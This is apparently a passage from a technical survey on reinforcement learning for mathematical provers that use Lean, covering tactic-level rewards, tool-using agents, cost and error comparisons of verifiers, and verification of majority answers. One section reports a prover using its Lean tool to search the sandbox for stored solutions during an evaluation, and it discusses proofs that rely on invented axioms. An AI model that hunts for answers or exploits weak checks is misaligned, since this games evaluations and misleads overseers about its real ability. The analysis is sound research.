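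More recent provers learn to work with Lean over many steps. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 learned to call tools during training. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Whole-proof models had done much worse on such problems. In Del Tredici and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved only 47 of 660 older Putnam problems, despite 1,024 attempts at each.

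### Rewarding individual tactics

A failed Lean proof can contain many sound steps, but a whole-proof reward gives every step the same low score. Kim and Yun therefore used Lean's error log to score each tactic. Every tactic in an accepted proof gets 1. In a rejected proof, the tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the failing tactic and everything after it get −0.1.

The later tactics count as failures because the model wrote them as a continuation of an invalid proof. Each tactic's advantage is its score minus the average whole-proof reward for the group. Training adds this advantage only to the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic and so determines what the step will do.

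The table works out the total advantage in a group of eight, including the usual GRPO advantage.

| Part of a proof | Two proofs accepted | No proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic in an accepted proof | +2.48 | – |
| First token of a tactic before the error | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| First token of a failing or later tactic | −0.93 | −0.10 |
| Other tokens in a rejected proof | −0.58 | 0 |

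Even when every proof attempt fails, this method pushes the policy away from the tactics it used, and twice as hard from the ones that failed. But it gives no positive reward for partial progress, so the policy can't learn from it which approach would work. Withholding that reward is sensible, because if every legal tactic earned one, a policy could collect rewards by adding harmless steps that never lead to a proof.

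Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples. The table shows the main comparison and several controls. ProofNet contains undergraduate problems.

| Reward | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 18.3% | 17.9% |
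| Whole proof and tactics | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| Same, without the first-error rule | 58.2% | 17.4% | 18.3% |
| Same, with equal penalties for sound and failing tactics | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Same, with the tactic advantage on every token | 57.8% | 18.1% | 18.1% |

Adding tactic rewards to the whole-proof reward raised the score on miniF2F by 1.3 points, or about three of its 244 test problems. On ProofNet, it raised the score by 1.2 points with 32 attempts but gave no gain with 64.

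In the control run with equal penalties, the reward didn't distinguish sound tactics from failing ones, yet the model still scored 58.7% on miniF2F. More than half of the gain over the whole-proof reward may therefore come from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic, or from what the model learned from groups in which every proof failed. The ProofNet results give more support to distinguishing sound steps from failing ones, but the differences there are about one point.

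The time limit for checking also affected the results. With only 5 seconds per proof, Lean rejected many proofs that it hadn't finished checking, and training gave the worst results. Limits of 10 to 30 seconds worked better, and 15 seconds was best overall. Kim and Yun suggest that a moderate limit encourages short, efficient proofs. The limit also gives a valid but slow proof the same reward as a wrong one.

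Ji and colleagues also tried rewards based on Lean's detailed feedback, without good results. The idea is promising, but so far its benefit depends on details such as the size of the penalties and where they apply. Kim and Yun acknowledge that their fixed scores were somewhat sensitive to the model and dataset. Their models also wrote Lean code without reasoning in prose, so the method may need changes for provers that write out long reasoning before a proof.

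### A prover that looked for stored solutions

Lean's kernel can reject a false proof, but it doesn't check how a model obtained a correct one. Moalla and colleagues observed a model using its Lean tool, which was meant for testing fragments of proofs, like a command line to search the sandbox's files for a stored solution. The files contained no solutions, so the search only wasted time.

This happened during an evaluation, but similar behaviour could earn reward in training. If the model had found a file containing the proof and copied it, the proof would have been valid, and both the kernel and Comparator would have accepted it. In training, this would have reinforced searching for files instead of proving theorems. The defence is to keep solutions out of the sandbox.

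Moalla and colleagues responded by telling the model that the sandbox held no solutions and that it should search for useful lemmas instead. They also warned it against guessing the name of a hidden proof or writing code to inspect the environment. Instructions may be enough for an evaluation, but they are a weak safeguard in training if ignoring them earns a reward.

*h1* relies on SafeVerify to catch fake proofs, but some evaluations are less strict. Del Tredici and colleagues counted a proof as correct if it compiled and contained no `sorry`, which could let through a proof based on an invented axiom.

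### Does practice in Lean carry over?

Training on formal proofs seems to help models prove theorems in Lean on subjects outside their training. Ji and colleagues trained on competition problems, yet their model based on Kimina-Prover gained 6.4 points on ProofNet's undergraduate problems.

Del Tredici and colleagues are more sceptical. They tested two dedicated provers and a general model, Claude Sonnet 4, on three sets of Lean problems. Their own system, Ax-Prover, gives Sonnet 4 access to Lean tools.

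| System | Competition problems | Abstract algebra | Quantum theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 5% | 8% | 40% |
| Kimina-Prover, 72B | 31% | 13% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 28% | 24% | 61% |
| Ax-Prover | 51% | 64% | 96% |

Dedicated provers fall far behind Ax-Prover in algebra and quantum theory, and the Ax-Prover paper concludes that they fail to generalise beyond the kind of mathematics they trained on. But the provers also beat Sonnet 4 without tools in every subject, so some of what they learned was useful outside competition mathematics.

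All these benchmarks require proofs in Lean, so they don't measure whether formal training also improves reasoning in prose. Transfer may be only partial. Gemini failed to turn correct prose proofs into Lean, which suggests that much of what a new prover has to learn is specific to Lean, such as the names of library theorems and the exact form of each tactic. Skill at planning proofs and choosing useful lemmas is more likely to transfer. Testing this would require training the same model with and without Lean rewards, then comparing the prose proofs from the two versions.

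### General models with Lean tools

Ax-Prover's results raise the question of whether dedicated provers are necessary. Its model sketches the proof, turns each step into a Lean statement, and proves these statements one by one. It can get the remaining goals and error messages from Lean or search the library for theorems. On the hardest competition problems in the test, it used these tools about 100 times per problem.

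The comparison with dedicated provers isn't equal, because on most of the tests they had to write the whole proof in one attempt. The exception is Kimina-Prover's competition score, which comes from its own training run, with many attempts per problem. Ax-Prover also cost more, at about $4,000 per 1,000 problems, compared with $2,000 for Kimina-Prover and $300 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Still, with a newer Claude model, Ax-Prover solved 92 of the 660 older Putnam problems, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with 1,024 attempts per problem.

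Kung and colleagues' LEAP gives a general model a more elaborate procedure. For each goal, it first tries a direct proof. If that fails, the model proposes lemmas and writes a proof that uses them, and Lean checks that the goal follows from the lemmas. Another model call judges whether the lemmas are easier than the original goal. The system stores the lemmas in a shared graph so it can reuse a proven lemma in several approaches.

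With Gemini 3.1 Pro, LEAP solved 83.3% of the basic olympiad problems and 56.7% of the advanced ones, compared with 20% and 3.3% for 128 single attempts by the same model. LEAP also solved all 12 Putnam problems from 2025. Neither Gemini alone nor Goedel-Prover-V2, a dedicated prover with 32 billion parameters, solved any of them in 128 attempts.

LEAP's structure may matter less than the chance to revise. In *h1*, the model edits a Lean file, reads the feedback and keeps going. Another model call occasionally summarises progress so that the context doesn't grow too long. With the same Gemini model, this simple loop also solved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems, at about $7 each.

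The details of the tools still matter. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on 100 Putnam problems with a limit of $20 per problem. It solved 69 in *h1* but only 18 in another simple system, which made it rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. Without *h1*'s library search and its tools for inspecting code and testing fragments, the model solved 49.

Other systems can be compared directly with AlphaProof on 100 research conjectures that mathematicians have already settled, though the systems had different budgets. The scores in the table come from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), except for the two *h1* results.

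| System | Conjectures solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single attempt | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, single attempt | 26.5% |
| Leanstral 1.5, an open model specialised for Lean | 38.0% |
| AlphaProof, slightly improved since 2024 | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Lean tools | 62.0% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, development version | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in *h1* | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in *h1* | 78% |

More search didn't close the gap for AlphaProof, which had already solved 43.1% with a sixteenth of the search steps. Cheap general models can also compete. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 64% in *h1* with a limit of $4.89 per problem.

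AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind system, combines the two approaches. Gemini writes and revises proof sketches, and AlphaProof attempts the subgoals. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Nexus resolved nine of 353 open problems from Paul Erdős's list and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Nexus proved one Erdős problem on which all 16 attempts with *h1* ended in Lean timeouts, so its extra components can help. But Kung and colleagues report that LEAP proved all nine Erdős problems without AlphaProof.

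Dedicated provers also become outdated as Lean's library changes. Del Tredici and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used a theorem's old name, which had changed almost two months before the model's release. A general model with a search tool can look up the current name, but a prover without tools needs retraining.

On this evidence, a separate model that only writes Lean proofs is now hard to justify as the main part of a prover. Aarhus University, where one of Nexus's developers works, also says the strongest current systems are typically agents built on general models. A Lean-only model may still be worth using for routine subgoals if it is fast and cheap enough to run.

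Training on Lean's verdict may still be valuable. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that most frontier models are black boxes, so outsiders can't tell how much Lean training these models have had. A general-purpose model isn't built only for proofs, but its developers may well have included Lean rewards in its training. Seed-Prover 1.5 shows that a model can learn to use Lean's tools through training as well as through instructions, and developers could include the same training in a general-purpose model.

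## Coverage, cost and errors compared, and signals combined

Lean can't check solutions to a problem that nobody has translated into its formal language, and an answer checker can't check proofs. A learned grader can handle both untranslated problems and proofs, but it accepts more wrong solutions than Lean or an answer checker. The table compares these three sources with majority voting and a pipeline that translates a final answer into Lean and then tries to prove it.

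Gupta and Joshi report the error rates for answer checkers and learned graders on MATH-500. The price per proof comes from Grayzel's comparison of graders, and the figures for translated answers come from *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

| Source | Problems covered | Needed beforehand | Cost per judgment | Usual error | Can training exploit it? | What acceptance establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
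| Answer checker | Short final answers | A correct key | No measured time | Rejects 10.4% of correct answers, accepts no wrong ones | Rarely | The answer matches the key |
| Learned grader | Any written solution | A capable model, ideally trained on expert scores | $0.0016 to $0.16 per proof | Accepts 33.6% of wrong answers, rejects 16.2% of correct ones | Often | A model found no serious error |
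| Majority vote | Answers that a program can compare | Nothing outside the policy | Little beyond sampling | Wrong majority on 26% of MATH-500 and 73% of AIME 2024 questions | Yes, by giving the same answer every time | The policy often gives this answer |
| Lean, with proofs by the policy | Theorems with a formal statement | A faithful statement and its definitions | Up to 15 seconds at the limit that worked best for Kim and Yun | Rejects proofs that are incomplete or too slow, at an unknown rate | Through a wrong statement, a weak check or a kernel bug | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
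| Lean, with translated answers | Problems that a model can translate | A translator, a consistency checker and a prover | About 1.6 seconds, averaged over a batch | Misses 12% of correct answers, and 15.5% of accepted ones are wrong | Possibly, through bad translations; not measured | The translated statement is provable |

Some verifiers don't err in the direction that is usual for their type. In one test that Gupta and Joshi mention, the learned reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

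Coverage also varies within a row. Chen and colleagues' translator produced a Lean statement that compiled for 97.1% of miniF2F problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems. Some of these statements would still have had the wrong meaning.

### The same 10,000 attempts, judged four ways

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at each of 1,250 problems and half of the 10,000 attempts are correct. Every problem has a stored answer and can be stated in Lean, so all the judges can work on it. The example makes these assumptions:

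- The answer checker takes 10 milliseconds per attempt on one processor core. This is a guess, and a difficult symbolic comparison can take much longer.
- A model with 72 billion parameters grades each attempt four times and writes 464 tokens each time. It gets through 128 attempts in 80 seconds, as in Chen and colleagues' training runs.
- If the policy writes formal proofs, Lean uses one core for the full 15 seconds on each.
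- If the policy writes prose, other models translate each final answer into Lean and try to prove it, at 128 answers per 200 seconds. The prover writes 5,858 tokens per try and makes between one and 16 tries.

| Judge | Tokens written by the judge | Time | Correct attempts rejected | Wrong attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | None | Under 2 minutes | 520 | 0 |
| Model grader | 19 million | 1.7 hours | 195 | About 1,530 |
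| Lean, with formal proofs | None | 42 core-hours, or 26 minutes on 96 cores | Unknown | 0, if the statements and checks are sound |
| Lean, with translated answers | 59 to 937 million, plus translation | 4.3 hours | 600 | About 810 |

The errors for the model grader and the translated answers come from the precision and recall that Chen and colleagues measured on their own training problems. The answer checker's errors come from a different test, so only large differences between the rows mean much.

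Writing the 10,000 attempts and updating the policy would take about 16 minutes at the speed of the same training runs. Grading every attempt separately would take more than six times as long. In practice, attempts with the same final answer can share a verdict, which saves much of the grading time.

Proofs can't share verdicts in this way. At Grayzel's prices, grading 10,000 olympiad proofs four times each would cost $64 with GPT-OSS-120B and $6,400 with Claude Opus 4.7. With 64 gradings per proof, as in DeepSeek's contest search, the costs would rise to about $1,000 and $102,000, respectively.

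The formal proofs seem to require few resources in this example because the table leaves out the work of producing them. Someone has to write 1,250 faithful formal statements, and the policy has to be good enough at Lean to prove half of them.

### Checking 13 million lines

A very large proof takes far more computing power to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, which a team of Claude agents wrote in about eleven days. Buzzard compiled it on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's mathematical library. The proof then passed Comparator.

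A trainer wouldn't need to run such a check for every reward. The agents worked on a shared platform where each theorem was a separate task with its own proof, so a failed attempt affected only one small part of the project. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false statements early. Separating the tasks and checking statements first would also save work in training.

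### A cheap check followed by a costly one

The hybrids of rules and models described earlier reward a solution if either check accepts it. A trainer who cares about the reasoning can require both checks to accept:

1. The answer checker rejects every attempt with a wrong final answer.
2. A model grader reads the reasoning in the remaining attempts.
3. An attempt earns the reward only if the grader accepts it too.

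In the budget example, 4,480 attempts would reach the second step, so the grader would have less than half as many attempts to grade. Suppose half of these have flawed reasoning, and the grader accepts 30% of the flawed attempts and 95% of the sound ones. Flawed attempts would then receive 24% of the rewards, compared with 50% using the answer checker alone.

The combination can't recover a correct answer that the first check rejects. It also doesn't protect against a bad argument that reads well and ends in the right answer, because the answer checker ignores the argument.

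Lean's compiler can serve as a check that takes little compute when the task is translating problems into Lean. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained a translator with a reward based on whether the statement compiled and whether a model judged it consistent with the original problem. Training on only 859 unlabelled problems raised its single-attempt accuracy on ProofNet from 4.0% to 26.2%. Only the judging model checks the meaning, so a mistranslation that compiles still earns the full reward if that model misses it.

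### Calibrating a grader on formal proofs

Lean could also help a trainer measure how far to trust a grader of prose proofs. This design seems to be untested as a source of rewards, but it could work as follows:

1. Collect formal proofs that Lean has accepted, for theorems with trusted statements.
2. Have a model rewrite each proof in prose, then make a second copy with one step changed to something false. Lean can confirm that the changed step is false by checking a proof of its negation.
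3. Run the grader on both copies and record its error rates at different passing scores.
4. Choose the passing score that suits the difficulty of the training problems.

The passing score matters most on problems that the policy rarely solves. On those problems, a stricter standard can greatly raise the share of accepted proofs that are correct, as in Moshkov and colleagues' comparison of strict and lenient grading. With measured error rates, the trainer could estimate that share before training starts.

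Bastounis and colleagues found that a model translating prose into Lean may silently repair errors in the prose. Starting from formal proofs avoids this problem. However, the rewriting model can introduce its own errors, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a policy makes. The measured rates would also become outdated as training changed the policy's proofs.

### A Lean check on the majority answer

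Majority voting needs no answer key but can reinforce a wrong consensus. Chen and colleagues' method, JURY-RL, uses Lean to decide whether the majority answer deserves a reward:

1. The policy writes eight solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate.
2. A translator writes up to eight Lean statements that this answer is correct, and a second model selects one that matches the problem.
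3. A prover makes up to 16 attempts to prove the selected statement.
4. If Lean accepts a proof, the solutions with the candidate answer get 1 and the others get 0.
5. If no proof passes, a fallback reward applies.

The vote reduces checking time, because Lean checks only one answer per problem. For the 1,250 problems in the budget example, checking would take 33 minutes instead of 4.3 hours. The system also stores its verdicts, so later rounds can reuse them when the same answer comes up.

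Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks, four of which test programming, instruction following or general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote without Lean | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Lean, with JURY-RL's fallback | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
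| Lean, with 0 for all if no proof passes | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Lean, but the majority is rewarded anyway | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

On these averages, the Lean check did nearly as well as true labels, with 35.40 against 35.56 for the smallest model. But the last row gives a reason to doubt comparisons this close. The method in that row rewards the majority answer whether or not Lean proves it, which is the same as ordinary majority voting, yet its score differs from the majority-voting row by more than 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Either the runs differed in some other way, or results vary a lot from run to run.

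The two methods tied overall on Qwen2.5-7B, but their results also differed by subject. Training on true labels averaged 48.4 on the five mathematics benchmarks and JURY-RL averaged 46.9, while JURY-RL did better on general knowledge. However, JURY-RL did better on mathematics in the same paper's separate comparison of single attempts, so it is unclear which method was better in that subject.

**The fallback.** When no proof passes, giving every solution 0 would teach the policy nothing. JURY-RL instead penalises the majority slightly and rewards the more popular of the other answers:

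majority solution: −cα + cα²

other solution: α(z − z̄) + cα²

α is the majority's share of the solutions and c is 0.01. For each solution outside the majority, z is the share of the *other* non-majority solutions that give the same answer, and z̄ is the average of z. The table shows the resulting advantages after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Split of eight answers | Most common answer | Second | Third |
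|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 | −0.02 | +0.84 | −2.42 |
| 5, 3 | −0.77 | +1.29 | – |
| 8 | 0 | – | – |

The fallback therefore reinforces the second most common answer, which Lean hasn't proved either. In the 5–3 split, the raw rewards differ only slightly, but GRPO's division turns that difference into a full-strength update. If the majority was right and the prover failed to prove it, training pushes the policy towards a wrong answer. If all eight solutions agree on a wrong answer, the fallback has no effect.

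With Qwen2.5-7B, Lean initially verified 53.0% of the majority answers, although only 50.9% were correct. At the measured precision of 84.5%, the check would have rewarded a wrong answer on about 8 in every 100 problems. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the translation steps. Lean can't catch them, and the vote may not either, because the policy and the translator can misread a problem in the same way.

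The method also missed a correct minority answer on 5.4% to 9.3% of the problems, depending on the stage of training. Checking the two or three most common answers didn't improve the results, mainly because most groups with a wrong majority contained no correct solution.

### Proof first, vote second

In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reverse the order. Their system selects answers at test time, though the selected answers could also serve as training labels. A solver proposes several answers, and a translator writes one Lean statement with a blank where the answer goes. A trained prover then picks an answer it can prove, or sometimes proposes a new one, and writes the proof. If no proof passes after eight tries, the system uses the most common answer.

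With the weakest solver tested, this method answered 59.8% of 630 competition problems correctly, compared with 52.9% for voting alone and 55.6% for a version that tried to prove each candidate separately. Across both provers, it needed 16,400 tokens per problem to match the final accuracy that separate proofs reached with 104,700.

All the candidates now depend on the same translation, but the method can expose some translation errors. In one example, 12 sweets are shared so that each child gets 4, and the problem asks for the number of children. The translation left out the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6. Because the problem has only one answer, the two proofs show that the formal statement is wrong. During training, the prover earned a double reward for a proof that worked for two answers.

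This test flagged 1.8% of the statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol and at least 6.1% of those written by smaller open translators. It can't detect a mistranslation whose only possible answer is wrong.

### Formal proof or graded prose as the main signal

De Moura argues for formal proof in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, based on the small kernel and independent checkers described earlier. For training, the argument is strongest on hard problems, where false positives do the most damage.

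Limited coverage has been the main objection to formal proof checkers, and Anthropic's eleven-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem weakens it. Buzzard concludes from the project that AI will be able to formalise modern research as it appears, and he expects this to expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never written down. But the theorem has a one-line statement and a well-documented proof, so the project is weaker evidence about new areas whose definitions are missing from Lean's library.

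Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek argue for grading proofs written in prose. They note that people can find mistakes in a proof without a reference solution, and argue that a model can learn to do the same, which would let it work on open problems. They also expect that the harder it is to find a real flaw in a proof, the better the proof is likely to be. Their strongest evidence is that the model scored 28 points above the best human score on the 2024 Putnam competition.

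That result shows that a grader can help produce a very strong prover, but the grader has to keep improving. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, according to Gupta and Joshi, one grader recognised 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Grayzel's graders agreed with people on 80% to 88% of proofs, which would put most of them between those two levels, though the tasks were different.

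Contest results can't settle the dispute because the competing systems differ in their base models, search methods and computing budgets. Lean has a lower error rate when a problem has a trusted formal statement. Otherwise, the choice is between using a prose grader and leaving the problem out of training.

### What laboratories disclose

DeepSeek has published the most detail about how it trains on graded proofs, including the source of its problems, the scoring scale and the reward formula. It also discloses that in each round, the team trained the grader first and then used it as the starting point for the prover. From the second round, the grader started from a model that combined both skills. The two may therefore miss similar errors.

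The description of the automatic labelling doesn't give values for the number of analyses (n), the number of checks on each (m), or the number of confirmed analyses needed (k). It also gives no rate of agreement to support the claim that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments".

MiniMax has described its failed grader and the layered system that replaced it, and NVIDIA has published its reward weights. Google DeepMind has disclosed that AlphaProof trained on Lean's proof-checking results, but AlphaProof is a specialised system, so this doesn't show which rewards the company used to train its general models.

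Outsiders know less about how most leading general models were trained, including how much of the training used Lean. Anthropic has published extracts from Claude's reasoning during the Fermat project, and OpenAI has released Lean code with many of its mathematics papers. These help others examine the results, but they don't show how a model learned to use Lean well. It may have learned from Lean rewards, from imitating existing proofs, or from general training in programming.
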